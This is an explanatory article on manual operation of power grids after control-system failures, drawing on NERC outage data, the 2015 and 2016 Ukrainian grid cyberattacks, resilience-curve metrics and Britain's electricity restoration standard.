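# Manual operation and recovery time after infrastructure control systems fail

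## What does it mean to run infrastructure by hand?

Operators run power grids, pipelines, waterworks and large factories through control systems, the computers, networks and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. Engineers call these systems operational technology (OT) to distinguish them from the office IT that handles email and billing. OT lets a few people in a control room monitor and control equipment spread over hundreds of kilometres, much of it at unstaffed sites. When the computers fail, or operators can no longer trust them, people have to find another way to check what the equipment is doing and change it.

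How soon a service returns after its control system fails depends partly on how well people can run it manually. Running it "by hand" covers several jobs, which need different people, tools and wiring. Following a single command across an electric grid shows where these jobs arise.

### One command, from the screen to the breaker

Suppose an operator wants to take a transmission line out of service. The line ends at a substation, a yard of transformers and switches, where a circuit breaker can interrupt the current. The operator selects the breaker's symbol on the control-room screen and orders the breaker to open.

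The order goes first to SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system that operators in a control room use to monitor and control distant equipment. A front-end processor, a computer that handles messages to and from the field for the main server, sends the order out over fibre, microwave or radio. At the substation, a remote terminal unit (RTU) converts the message into an electrical signal to the breaker's operating mechanism. The contacts separate and the current stops. The RTU then reads the breaker's new position and sends it back along the same path, and the symbol on the operator's screen changes.

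On a transmission grid, SCADA also feeds the energy management system (EMS), software that helps operators analyse and run the grid. One EMS program, the state estimator, combines field measurements with a model of the network to calculate values that no instrument measures. Another, contingency analysis, uses the estimator's result to simulate the loss of a line or a generator and warn operators of potential problems. A third, automatic generation control, sends power plants new output targets. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's high-voltage grid, explains in a reference document printed in its *Agenda Reliability and Security Technical Committee* (2024) that all three programs need SCADA's data and that contingency analysis also needs the estimator. A SCADA failure therefore stops the analysis too, while if only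 the analysis fails, the operator can still open the breaker but has less information about whether it is safe to do so.

Where a person can step in depends on which link has broken. If the analysis software fails, engineers can run studies on separate computers. If the SCADA servers fail, operators can switch to a backup system or move to a backup control centre, and the rest of the chain works as before. A network failure is harder to work around. Grid companies told staff at FERC, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, that operators' screens may then stay on even though SCADA is not working. If the break is on the final connection to a substation, a second control centre doesn't help, and someone has to go to the substation.

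When a remote terminal unit (RTU) fails, the control room can no longer monitor that unit's site. NERC's remedy is to staff the substation so that a person there can report its condition. That person can often open the breaker from a panel whose wiring bypasses the RTU. If the panel is dead too, a worker can trip many types of breaker using the mechanism on the device itself. If the breaker has jammed or burnt, it can't be operated by hand, and the crew must cut off the line somewhere else and start a repair.

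### Three kinds of manual work

*Hand operation* means moving a breaker, switch or valve at the device itself. *Local operation* means controlling equipment from a panel or screen at the same site. In *phone dispatch*, a control room directs people at the sites by voice.

Hand operation depends on the least technology, since the device and its mechanism are nearly all that has to work. Local operation also needs the site's wiring and batteries, and often its computers. In a modern waterworks, the "panel" may be a touchscreen connected to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs a machine or process on site. A worker at that screen does not need the distant control room but still relies on the software in the building.

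Phone dispatch replaces the data link between a dispatcher in the control room, who tracks the whole system, and a worker who can see only one yard. The dispatcher names the breaker, the worker opens it by hand or from the panel and reports the result, and the dispatcher updates the diagram before giving the next instruction. A real recovery therefore combines hand operation, panel operation and phone dispatch. Opening the right breaker at the wrong moment can make matters worse, so voice contact is very important once SCADA has failed.

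### Loss of view, loss of control and damage

Control-system failures can leave operators unable to see the true state of the equipment (*loss of view*) or to command it remotely (*loss of control*). A screen showing frozen or false readings is also a loss of view, and operators may take longer to notice it than a blank screen.

Operators often lose view and control together, because readings and commands share the same servers and cables, but they can lose either one alone. An operator who has lost only control can see a line overload but must send someone to relieve it. An operator who has lost only view can still issue commands but cannot see their effect. A company can restore some view with people who can read a meter and report the figure, but it needs people qualified to switch high-voltage equipment to restore control. Some of the companies that FERC staff interviewed would therefore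 send line-maintenance and construction workers to monitor substations, a job they do not normally do.

NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) defines control a little more broadly than remote command, as the ability to take or direct actions that keep the grid reliable, including by issuing operating instructions. By that definition, a control room with working telephones and staffed substations still has some control. The narrower sense is more useful for working out which functions people would have to take over.

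Losing control of equipment is different from damaging it. A breaker that receives no command generally stays in its current position, and a closed one keeps carrying power, so customers may notice nothing while the control room cannot monitor the grid. People at the sites can make up for the lost data link. A burnt-out transformer has to be repaired or replaced, and until then crews can at most route power around it. A loss of control can lead to damage, since an overload may go unseen, but an estimate of recovery time has to treat the two separately.

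### What goes on working without SCADA

When SCADA fails, local devices usually still do some of the work automatically. A protective relay measures the current at its own substation and trips the breaker when a fault appears, normally without a message from the control room. A PLC at a pumping station can start a pump when the water in a tank falls to a set level. A governor on a generator adjusts the flow of steam, water or fuel to hold the machine's speed.

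Running infrastructure by hand usually means that people take over the supervisory layer's work of monitoring the whole system, choosing targets and sequencing switching. When automatic generation control fails, for instance, dispatchers can telephone new output targets to the power plants, while the governors keep correcting speed from one second to the next. The companies in the FERC study planned to manage frequency this way even when restarting after a blackout. Plant staff would control frequency with the plant's own equipment and report it to the control room by voice.

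Manual operation of a large system still depends on a good deal of working automation. Local controllers are computers too, and a fault or an attack can reach them. FERC's team asked what would happen if a generator lost the digital controls it uses to hold the frequency of an island, a section of grid running separately from the rest. The companies would hand the task to another generator or fall back on a different island in their plans. None of them proposed having a person control the frequency by hand, and some processes move too fast for people to react.

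### What manual capacity consists of

Manual capacity is the equipment, people, skill, information and communications needed to run a system by hand. It starts with working local controls, such as a panel switch that is connected to the equipment and has been tested recently. Workers must be able to reach the controls, which takes keys, vehicles and passable roads, and must know how to use them safely.

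They also need to know what is connected to what. A dispatcher without SCADA works from diagrams, and a paper diagram doesn't show changes made since its last revision. NERC advises companies to update the grid models in the EMS promptly whenever they add or retire equipment, because an outdated model produces wrong results. An outdated paper diagram can also mislead dispatchers, and there is no software to flag the mismatch. If the current drawings are stored only on the failed network, dispatchers can't use them.

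Most of the extra work of running infrastructure by hand is done through voice communication. Every company in the FERC study had more than one way to talk to its field crews and power plants, and all worried that a large emergency would overload the public mobile network. Those that relied on satellite phones said that bandwidth was limited and that the delay made conversation harder. Most companies preferred to own their backup systems so they would not have to wait for an outside supplier in a crisis.

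Crews working by hand still need backup power, because radios, panels and RTUs run on substation batteries that eventually drain. In one FERC scenario, SCADA is partly available at first, but the restart is delayed, batteries run down across many substations, and the RTUs stop working. Slow manual work can therefore leave crews without the equipment that would have made it faster. FERC's staff recommended that priority sites have backup power that outlasts the usual battery life, and some companies already check that their stored generator fuel has not gone stale.

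These parts do not substitute for one another. Skilled workers cannot carry out a coordinated switching plan without radios, and even with excellent radios they can do little if the panel in front of them no longer controls anything. All eight companies told FERC that they had enough people to carry out their plans without SCADA, partly because some substations would not need anyone, or would need someone only part of the time. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the companies were volunteers chosen partly for their competence and experience of emergencies, and they were describing what they planned to do.

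### How often grid control rooms lose their tools

Such failures are fairly common and mostly short. Between 2019 and 2023 NERC received reports of 263 events in which a North American grid organisation lost one or more EMS functions for at least 30 minutes. NERC counts SCADA as part of the EMS, so these events range from the loss of a single analysis program to a control room with no working tools.

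| Function lost | What the control room loses | Events, 2019–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All monitoring or control, including SCADA | Field readings, remote switching, or both | 140 |
| State estimator or contingency analysis | Calculated values and warnings about the next failure | 89 |
| RTUs | Readings from particular sites and commands to them | 25 |
| Data links between control centres | Readings shared by other grid organisations | 6 |
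| Automatic generation control | Automatic output targets for power plants | 3 |

The events lasted about 73 minutes on average, and none led to the loss of a generator, a transmission line or any customer's supply. Of the 140 complete losses, communications faults caused 49, maintenance work 39, software 31, and problems with the building or its power supply 21.

For 2020 to 2024, NERC reports an average outage of 77 minutes and 99.992 percent availability for these systems, or roughly 42 minutes of outage a year. There were 42 events in 2024, up from 33 the year before, and 27 of them were complete losses. Again, no customer lost power. In one type of failure, operators worked in one control centre while their EMS ran in another, and the link between the two went down, in some cases because a software licence had expired. Another organisation lost all monitoring and control when it replaced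 a failed satellite clock and set up the time signal incorrectly. On the western grid alone, WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* lists three further losses of monitoring or control in the last quarter of 2025.

The long-run trend is harder to interpret. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations 2018 2020* refers to 521 events between October 2013 and April 2019, or about 95 a year, roughly twice the recent rate. But in April 2019 a revised standard limited mandatory reporting to complete losses and made reports of partial losses voluntary. NERC also credits real improvement, such as round-the-clock support teams that fix analysis software before an outage reaches 30 minutes. Those shorter outages are not counted, which overstates availability and raises the average duration.

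The absence of lost supply also needs careful interpretation. During an EMS outage, companies staff substations, ask their neighbours to keep watch and may postpone non-urgent switching. For an hour or so, on a grid that is otherwise healthy, running by hand can consist largely of monitoring, with little switching. NERC cautions that the same failure could hinder operators' decisions during a disturbance. The FERC study, which cited the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's grid as a reason for the research, assumed a blackout and a simultaneous loss of SCADA. People would then have to switch, restart and reconnect equipment as well as monitor it, and all eight companies expected the work to take longer.

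## How did Ukrainian operators restore power in 2015?

On 23 December 2015 attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies, opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. It was the first blackout that investigators publicly traced to a cyberattack. Staff restored power within one to six hours, mainly by driving to the substations and closing the breakers there. The recovery is now a standard example in arguments for keeping manual controls, although several circumstances made it easier than it might be elsewhere.

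All three companies run distribution networks, which carry power from the national transmission grid to homes and businesses. Kyivoblenergo serves the region around the capital, and Prykarpattyaoblenergo and Chernivtsioblenergo serve two regions in the west. Kessler points out in *Lessons Learned from the Power Outage in Ukraine* that more than 225,000 people lost power, because each of the 225,000 "customers" is a connection such as a house or a factory.

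### The afternoon of 23 December

The first breaker opened at 15:30. *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (Whitehead, Owens and colleagues, 2017) puts the start of the attack on a second company one minute later and on the third at about 16:00. At first operators could still monitor the equipment, but they had lost control of it and could only watch as the cursors on their screens moved and opened breakers.

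Accounts differ on which company was hit first. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) puts the attacks on Chernivtsioblenergo and Kyivoblenergo at about 15:30 and the attack on Prykarpattyaoblenergo half an hour later. Sobczak and Behr (2016), in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*, write that the lights went out first in Prykarpattyaoblenergo's area.

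At 16:10, staff at one company disabled an administrator account that the attackers were using, but the attackers continued with another. Staff then shut down the entire SCADA system, and then the remote-access connection. One company blocked remote access in time to save only one substation. The attack lasted about an hour.

Shutting down SCADA also left the operators unable to monitor the network or control it remotely. They had little choice, because as long as the attackers could send commands, they could reopen any breaker a crew had just closed. Whitehead and colleagues describe the move to manual operation as the only way the companies could restore power.

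Field staff went to the substations, switched the equipment from automatic to manual mode and closed the breakers again, according to *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, an early analysis by SANS, a security training institute. Manual mode normally blocks remote commands to a breaker, so nobody can reopen it from a distance. With SCADA off, dispatchers had to follow the crews' progress by voice.

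At about 18:00 one control centre also lost its backup power, and its computers could not restart. Kyivoblenergo still reported that all its customers had electricity again by 18:56, less than three and a half hours after the first breakers opened. Most accounts put the longest outage at six hours, which would mean the other companies reconnected their last customers between about 21:30 and 22:00.

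The six-hour figure may make the blackout sound larger than it was. Whitehead and colleagues put the lost load at more than 130 megawatts. If all of that load had stayed off for six hours, about 780 megawatt-hours would have gone undelivered. Ukraine's energy ministry put the undelivered energy at no more than 73 megawatt-hours, which a 130-megawatt load would use in 34 minutes. Crews may have reconnected most of the load early and spent the remaining hours on a small part of it. The two figures may also cover different parts of the network, since 34 minutes is much shorter than the outage of about three hours for Kyivoblenergo's 80,000 customers.

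### Twenty-seven, thirty or more than fifty substations?

The number of places crews had to reach depended on how many substations were taken offline, and published counts differ by a factor of almost two. The lowest count, at least 27 across the three companies, is in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), produced by SANS and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. The analysts took that number from public statements and thought it was probably too low.

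The figure of 30 substations comes from a notice that Kyivoblenergo issued to its customers, which listed seven at 110 kilovolts and 23 at 35 kilovolts. E-ISAC also repeats this notice, even though its minimum for all three companies is lower than 30. Later writers, including Kessler and a former National Grid engineer in Dragos' *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack*, often apply the figure to the whole attack. That can't be right if the notice was accurate, because Kyivoblenergo had little more than a third of the customers who lost power.

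Whitehead and colleagues report that operators lost remote control of "more than 50" substations, which were connected to at least 17 local dispatch centres that the attackers had entered. Idaho National Laboratory makes the stronger claim that the attackers opened breakers at over 50 substations. These claims differ because a substation can lose remote control and still carry power. More than 50 is the best estimate of how many sites the companies had to run by hand. The number that lost power was probably above 30, but the public record is inconclusive.

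### What the attackers did to slow the recovery

The attackers expected the companies to try to restore power, so they sabotaged the equipment needed to do it. They erased files on workstations and servers, which left some unable to start. In at least one case, they also wiped a screen module built into a substation's RTU.

The attackers then corrupted the built-in software of serial-to-Ethernet converters at several substations so badly that the manufacturer could not repair the devices. These converters translate between the messages on a modern network and the older serial signals that much substation equipment uses. Without them, operators could not send commands to the breakers even from a working control room.

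The attackers cut backup power for a similar reason. They had scheduled the battery-backed supplies to switch off later that afternoon, including those for Kyivoblenergo's servers and Prykarpattyaoblenergo's telephone exchange.

Automated calls also jammed the companies' call centres. Polityuk (2016), in *Ukraine sees Russian hand in cyber attacks on power grid*, reports that the energy ministry found the calls came from inside Russia. Idaho National Laboratory says Kyivoblenergo's call centre was out of action for three hours. E-ISAC's analysts thought the main aim was to frustrate customers, but Kyivoblenergo said the calls slowed its response. When a distribution company has no SCADA, customer complaints are one of the few ways to find out which streets have no power, and Kyivoblenergo had lost both sources at the same time.

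A US government team later interviewed staff at the companies. The team concluded that the attackers took these steps to interfere with the expected restoration, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The team could not independently examine the technical evidence, but the interviews and documents supported one another.

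Most of this damage affected the following months more than the first six hours. A worker can still close a breaker at a substation with a ruined converter, although lost information and damaged communications did slow the crews that day. E-ISAC's analysts stress that neither the wiping nor the ruined converters caused the blackout, which required someone to open the breakers. SANS's analyst had seen many distribution companies temporarily lose SCADA without any customer losing power, which fits NERC's record of control-room failures in North America.

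### Almost a year without automation

The control systems took much longer to recover than the power supply. According to CISA's alert of February 2016, all three companies were still working under constraints. Idaho National Laboratory reported that more than two months after the attack, staff were still running substations by hand because they could not operate the breakers remotely. Robert Lee and Tim Conway, who helped investigate the attack, put the loss of automation at almost a year. In *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, they complain that people often misread the six-hour recovery as a defensive success and overlook the much longer recovery of the control systems.

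The delay occurred because the companies had to replace the ruined devices and be sure that the attackers were no longer in their networks. Sobczak and Behr report that the companies stayed in manual mode for months because they did not trust those networks enough to return to normal operation.

The investigators did not publish how many extra staff this took, but the scale can be estimated. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at a substation around the clock takes a little over four people working 40 hours each, before leave or illness. Fifty substations would need about 210 people. The Ukrainian companies probably used fewer, since one crew can look after several small rural sites when there are no faults. But the crew then has to drive to each fault, so customers wait longer than they would if a dispatcher could operate the switches from the control room. In effect, the companies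 were paying for manual labour as well as for automation they could not use.

### Why the power came back within hours

Explanations for the quick recovery usually start with old equipment. E&E News reported in 2016 that substations across the companies' networks still had Soviet-era manual controls, which let crews restore power by hand. These controls were clearly necessary, because sending crews to the breakers would have achieved much less if the breakers had responded only to network commands.

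Lee and Conway put more weight on the staff, who still knew how to run the network manually and were used to dealing with lightning strikes and broken equipment. Speaking to E&E News, Suzanne Spaulding of the US Department of Homeland Security also credited the "folks who got in trucks and knew where to go". Kessler says that customers in Ukraine routinely lost power, particularly in winter, so crews would have had regular practice at restoring it. However, nobody measured that practice or compared these crews with less experienced ones.

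Short distances probably helped too, though the evidence is indirect. If 17 local dispatch centres covered a little over 50 substations, each had about three, so crews based nearby may not have had far to travel. The weather was also unusually mild. Sobczak and Behr note that temperatures reached the 50s Fahrenheit (above 10 degrees Celsius) in much of the country, when the December average in Kyiv is below freezing. They mention this because it made the outage less dangerous, but it would also have made driving easier.

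The condition of the grid may have mattered more than any of these. The attackers had opened breakers without destroying transformers, lines or the breakers themselves, so crews had little to repair before restoring power. The transmission grid that fed the distribution companies was also still running, so closing a breaker reconnected a local network to a live supply. Nobody had to restart a dead grid from generators that need no outside power (a black start) or balance generation and demand while doing so. The US studies that followed the attack examined that much harder task.

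Staff also had a modest load to reconnect, 130 megawatts, so they could work through the substations without much risk of destabilizing the national grid. E-ISAC's analysts rated the impact on the Ukrainian power system as low because the blackout was short and affected a very small share of the country's consumers.

This kind of recovery required usable local controls, intact equipment and a live supply. A country with equally skilled crews but damaged transformers could not expect to have power back by evening. Practice, short drives and good weather affected how quickly power returned. One event cannot show how many hours each of these factors saved.

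### Would a more automated grid have taken longer?

Many people drew that conclusion, some as early as January 2016, when SANS praised the Ukrainian staff and warned that utilities which rely more on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems in the same way. Michael Assante, a co-author of E-ISAC's analysis who had travelled to Ukraine with the US team, later said that heavier automation made the American grid harder to restore completely. Miller Politics' *Cyberattacks Raise Alarm for U.S. Power Grid* quotes him alongside an expert from the consultancy Applied Control Solutions, who advised readers to "think six months and not six hours". Law in Action's *Hacking the Power Grid* reproduces a press article arguing that the more automated American and European grids are harder to attack successfully but would be much harder to fix afterwards.

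These judgements come from experts, but they are less independent than they look. Assante worked for SANS, and all of the judgements are based on the same 2015 attack in Ukraine. Nobody had a similar attack on a more automated grid to compare it with, or a measured recovery time for one.

The Ukrainian networks had enough automation for someone to open breakers remotely at many substations, which E-ISAC's analysts thought made the three companies attractive targets. The companies could still restore power by hand because they had kept the local controls when they added remote control. A company with less automation could recover more slowly if it had let its manual panels decay, so the level of automation is a poor guide to recovery time unless one also knows what happened to the manual equipment, the staff and the drawings.

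After restoring power, the Ukrainian companies kept it on for almost a year without automation. This also casts doubt on the six-month figure as an estimate of the harm from losing automation alone. A six-month blackout would require a further problem, such as destroyed transformers or substations that nobody could operate locally.

Kessler is more optimistic about newer grids, arguing that rooftop solar, batteries and small local grids that can run on their own will make a widespread blackout harder to cause. This bears on how likely and how large an attack would be, but not on how long people would need to restore such a grid by hand. The claim that automation lengthens recovery is plausible where automation has replaced the manual fallback. The Ukrainian case supports that claim only indirectly, by showing what crews could do because they still had the fallback.

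### Kyiv, December 2016

A year later, a second cyberattack hit Ukrenergo, which runs Ukraine's transmission grid. Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, a large substation outside Kyiv switched off. According to Nextgov's *Ukraine Investigates Suspected Cyberattack on Power Grid* (2016), Ukrenergo official Vsevolod Kovalchuk put the loss at 200 megawatts, about a fifth of the city's night-time consumption. In January, the company told Reuters that an attack was to blame (Polityuk, Vukmanovic and Jewkes, *Ukraine's power outage was a cyber attack*, 2017). Staff switched to manual control and restored power in a little over an hour.

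The 2016 attack cut off more load than the 2015 attack, but power came back sooner. The most obvious reason is that staff had to deal with only one substation, while the distribution companies had dozens in 2015. C4ISRNET's *Hackers' methods feel familiar in Ukraine power grid cyberattack* gives another reason, citing investigators who found restoration easier in 2016 because the attackers had only deactivated the RTUs, without doing permanent damage.

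In 2015 the attackers operated the stolen controls themselves, but in 2016 a program known as Industroyer or CRASHOVERRIDE opened the breakers. Researchers at UC Santa Cruz (2024) built a simulated control room and substation to study this program and a 2022 successor, and found that both ran without human involvement once in place. Lee and Conway estimate that the work 20 people did in 45 minutes in 2015 would now take 45 seconds. An attacker with such a tool could open breakers at many more sites without more people, while the defenders' work would grow with every site because crews still have to drive to each substation.

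### Manual restoration as a target

In 2019, Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the security company Dragos, argued that the blackout was only the first step of the Kyiv attack and that the attackers wanted staff to rush to restore power by hand, as their colleagues had done in 2015.

The program opened the breakers and then wiped computers so that operators could no longer see the state of the substation. It also contained a component for disabling protective relays. Staff under pressure to end the blackout would close the breakers manually without knowing that the relays were disabled. If a line had a fault, or current surged as the equipment was re-energized, no relay at the substation would cut off the current. This could damage transformers or other equipment and extend a blackout that should have lasted an hour to weeks or months.

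In 2015 the attackers tried to prevent operators from restoring power remotely but did little to the breakers' local controls. According to Slowik, the attackers in 2016 had learned from the 2015 recovery and tried to make manual restoration itself cause damage.

The component that targeted the relays failed because a programming error sent its messages to the wrong addresses. The relays kept working, and staff restored power without damaging anything, so nobody knows what would have happened if the component had worked. Disabling a relay does not create a fault, so harm would also have required a fault or an excessive current at the moment of reclosing. Even then, transmission grids usually have backup protection, some of it at neighbouring substations, that might have cut the current in time.

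Slowik also had to infer the attackers' intentions, using what the program could do and the order of events. The program contained addresses for particular relays, which suggests a plan for that substation. But Lee and Conway point out that it also had communication features the Kyiv attack did not need, so including a function does not prove that the attackers built their plan around it. Marina Krotofil, a researcher in control-system security, told Polityuk and colleagues that the attack was not supposed to have a large effect and had missed some of its goals. The missed goals would fit a failed attempt on the relays, but the limited aim fits poorly with a plan to wreck a major substation.

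Even if Slowik misjudged the motive, crews cannot assume after an attack that the protection at a substation still works, so they need to check the relays before they close a breaker. That takes time and people who know how to test relays at every site. The crews in 2015 restored power at dozens of substations in an afternoon and evening, and a company that had to make those checks first should expect to take longer.

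## How is recovery time measured after control is lost?

The 2015 attack in Ukraine left customers without power for up to six hours and the utilities without automation for almost a year. Recovery can therefore mean restoring service or restoring automation, and the claim that manual operation lengthens recovery is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which. Engineers usually start with a resilience curve, which plots the service delivered before, during and after a disruption.

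### From a triangle to a trapezoid

Michel Bruneau and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2003, for communities hit by earthquakes. In its simplest form, service drops at once and immediately starts to recover at a constant rate, so the missing service forms a triangle when plotted over time. The area of this "resilience triangle" is the total loss. A deep, short loss can have the same area as a shallow one that lasts longer.

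The triangle leaves out the period when service has stopped falling but has not started to recover. After a control failure, that period can be long, as operators work out what has happened and crews drive to the sites. Panteli, Mancarella and colleagues added this period in 2017 with their "resilience trapezoid", as *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) explains. In the trapezoid, service falls as the disturbance spreads, stays degraded for a time and then recovers.

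Four quantities describe such a curve. The *depth of loss* is the drop from normal service to the lowest level. The *delay* is the time spent at that level before recovery begins, and the *speed of recovery* is the service regained per hour. *Total lost service* is the area between the normal and actual service levels. Its unit here is the full-service hour, which is equivalent to losing the entire service for one hour. *Recent Advances in Resilient Multi-Energy Systems Against Climate Change* (2026) groups measures similarly, using distances on the curve for the size of a loss and slopes for the speed of change.

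Real recovery curves are less tidy because power returns in steps as each breaker closes. Researchers have drawn few of these curves from observed outages. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties* uses outage records to fill part of that gap, but they come from extreme weather, which damages equipment and may leave the control system working.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a failure cuts service to 40 percent of normal. With SCADA, recovery starts after one hour and takes six hours at a steady rate. By hand, it starts after two hours and takes twelve.

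| | With SCADA | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of loss | 60 percentage points | 60 percentage points |
| Delay | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Speed of recovery | 10 points per hour | 5 points per hour |
| Full service returns after | 7 hours | 14 hours |
| Service lost during the delay | 0.6 full-service hours | 1.2 full-service hours |
| Service lost during the climb | 1.8 full-service hours | 3.6 full-service hours |
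| Total lost service | 2.4 full-service hours | 4.8 full-service hours |

During the delay, 60 percent of the service is missing, so each hour costs 0.6 full-service hours. During the climb the shortfall shrinks evenly from 60 percent to nothing. It averages 30 percent, and each hour costs 0.3. In general:

total lost service = depth × (delay + half the climbing time)

Manual operation adds 2.4 full-service hours to the loss. The longer delay accounts for 0.6 of those hours and the slower climb for the other 1.8. An extra hour of delay adds twice as much to the loss as an extra hour of climbing, but in this example manual operation adds six hours of climbing and only one of delay.

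The split affects what a company should prepare for. If it stationed crews at the substations in advance and eliminated the manual delay, it would still lose 3.6 full-service hours, more than with SCADA. To reduce that loss, it would need enough crews to work at many sites at once. A company whose crews could switch quickly but had to wait half a day for access to the sites would instead need to shorten that wait.

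The example also assumes that service falls equally far in both cases. *Multidimensional Resilience for Electrical Power Systems* (Ortega Romero and Zografopoulos, 2026), a review of 120 studies, supports a similar assumption. It concludes that physical damage determines the initial drop, while digital control and communications mainly affect how steadily and how fast service returns. This fits a storm well, but it fits the review's own example of Ukraine in 2015 less well, because the attackers there caused the initial drop through the control system.

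### Service can return long before control

In Ukraine, a curve of delivered power would have returned to 100 percent on the night of the attack and would not have shown the months of manual operation that followed. It would also have stayed flat during the recent control-room failures in NERC's records, because none of them cut off power to any customers.

*A Comprehensive Framework based on Dynamic and Steady State Analysis* (2022) plots separate curves for infrastructure and operation during the same event. The infrastructure curve shows the condition of the components, while the operation curve also depends on demand, available generation and operators' corrective actions. But in January 2016 the Ukrainian companies' lines were largely intact and their customers had power, so both curves would have looked close to normal.

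A further curve for control functions would fill the gap. It could plot the share of substations that operators can monitor and command from the control room, perhaps weighted by the load each one supplies. Monitoring and command would need separate lines, since a company can recover one before the other. The curve should also exclude equipment that works but nobody trusts. In Ukraine, a count of repaired devices would have dated the recovery too early.

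The two curves affect each other. New faults take longer to deal with while the control curve is low, so an attack that cuts off service to customers for a few hours on the first night can keep adding to lost service for months. These later outages look like ordinary faults in the records.

### How much time does remote switching save?

*Boost Distribution System Restoration with Emergency Communication Vehicles Considering Cyber-Physical Interdependence* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2021) models the same damaged network with and without remote switching. The network is a standard test case with 123 connection points and a load of 3,385 kilowatts. At the start, the whole network has no power, four lines are broken, and the communications that normally carry remote commands are down. Four crews have to close switches and repair the lines, which takes two hours per line. The main supply becomes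 available after 30 minutes.

A crew needs 15 minutes plus driving time to operate a switch by hand, while a remote operation takes one minute. In two of the four cases, crews operate every switch by hand. In the other two, two vehicles carrying mobile radio stations restore contact with some of the switches, so the control room can operate those remotely.

| Plan | Switches operated remotely | All load restored after | Energy not delivered |
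|---|---|---|---|
| All manual, simple rule | 0 | 263 minutes | 12,194 kWh |
| All manual, optimised | 0 | 302 minutes | 9,646 kWh |
| Partly remote, vehicles stay in one place | 7 | 242 minutes | 8,754 kWh |
| Partly remote, vehicles move between sites | 11 | 169 minutes | 7,852 kWh |

In a comparison of the two fully optimised plans, the second and fourth, remote switching cut the time to full restoration by 44 percent and the undelivered energy by 19 percent. The energy saved would supply the whole network for about 32 minutes. A remote operation is 15 times faster than a manual one, but the gain was modest because crews still had to drive to the broken lines and repair them.

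The two manual plans show why the time taken to restore power to the last customer is a poor measure on its own. Under the simple rule, each crew repaired its lines first and then went to whichever switch was nearest. The crews finished 39 minutes earlier than under the optimised plan, but 26 percent more energy went undelivered because the optimised plan reconnected more load early on.

These results come from a simulation that assumes 15 minutes per switch. The model also assumes the location of the damage is known, which removes much of the difficulty of working without SCADA. The software had not proved that its manual plan was the best possible. A plan up to about 11 percent better on the combined score it was minimising could exist, which would narrow the gap. Ye and colleagues think the plan was already close to the best, since it stopped improving after 73 seconds of a 15-minute run.

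Safety rules can slow manual work further. *Switching Device-Cognizant Sequential Distribution System Restoration* (2020) models a network where crews may operate a manual switch only after its power is cut. A dispatcher may therefore have to leave a section without power, or switch it off again, until the crew has finished. The model by Ye and colleagues lets crews operate live switches, so it would understate the delay on a network with this rule.

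Some modelled effects are much larger, but they do not measure time. Ortega Romero and Zografopoulos simulated attacks inspired by one on Polish energy infrastructure in December 2025. They calculated a 46-fold increase in resilience loss when several kinds of failure coincided under bad outside conditions. They measured resilience loss on an index they designed themselves, so the result does not mean that an outage would last 46 times as long.

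### Why real blackouts do not settle the question

Recovery times from real events vary widely, mostly for reasons unrelated to manual switching. The International Energy Agency's *Electricity 2026* (2026) lists major outages from the previous year. Spain and Portugal restored power within 12 to 16 hours of their collapse in April, and Spain was helped by live connections to France and Morocco and by its own black-start plants. Chile was back to normal the morning after its February blackout. In Ireland, 39,000 people were without power for a week after Storm Éowyn, and the distribution company had to replace 3,000 poles and install about 900 kilometres of new conductor. In Jamaica, impassable roads held up crews after Hurricane Melissa, and some outages lasted more than three weeks.

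A ranking of these events by recovery time would mostly reflect physical damage and outside help. Skilled coordination cannot make up for heavy damage. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, American companies rerouted power, prioritized critical loads and placed crews carefully, but the scale of the destruction limited what they could restore, according to Ortega Romero and Zografopoulos.

The two Ukrainian attacks are more comparable, but they differed in both the number of substations involved and the damage to control equipment. Two events are too few to show how much each difference affected recovery time.

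The comparison also has a selection problem. Companies usually switch to manual operation when something has gone badly wrong, so manual recoveries would look slower than remote ones on average even if the method of switching made no difference. Selection could also make manual recoveries look faster, because a company whose local controls no longer work can't attempt one, and its long outage would probably be recorded as a repair.

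A utility's own records from before and after it installed remote switches would be better evidence, but the crews in the "before" period had a working control room to direct them, which crews would lack after a SCADA failure. The most direct test would be an exercise that repeats the same simulated fault on one network, with SCADA available to staff in some runs and not in others.

### Britain's restoration standard

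A recovery target sets one or more points that the curve has to reach. The British government announced one in April 2021 in *Introducing a new 'Electricity System Restoration Standard'*, a policy statement from BEIS, the department then responsible for energy. Britain had never had a nationwide power failure, but the department considered one a credible risk after similar events abroad. It based the target on an analysis that weighed the cost of preparation against the small chance of a very harmful blackout.

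The department made the target binding in October 2021, according to *GC0156* from the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Britain's electricity system. NESO must be able to restore 60 percent of demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand nationally within five days. Because the 24-hour target applies to each region, a quick recovery around London, for example, cannot make up for a slow one in northern Scotland. NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Standard* gives 31 December 2026 as the deadline for having everything in place.

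Two recoveries can meet this standard and still differ greatly in lost service. Suppose all demand is lost at the start. If power returns steadily to 60 percent at 24 hours and to 100 percent at five days, customers lose the equivalent of 36 hours of full service. If the first 60 percent returns all at once just before 24 hours, and the rest just before the end of the fifth day, they lose about 62 hours.

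As the deadline approached, NESO still expected the standard to take effect on time, but one of the supporting rules was late. NESO's *GC0186* (2026), a consultation from September, proposes changes to the Grid Code, the technical rules for companies connected to the grid. The changes would require network companies to switch fast enough to keep pace with the power plants during a restart. The final proposal is not due to reach Ofgem, the energy regulator, until May 2027. NESO said that finishing by the end of 2026 would be ideal but not critical, and the distribution companies had already told it they were confident they could switch fast enough.

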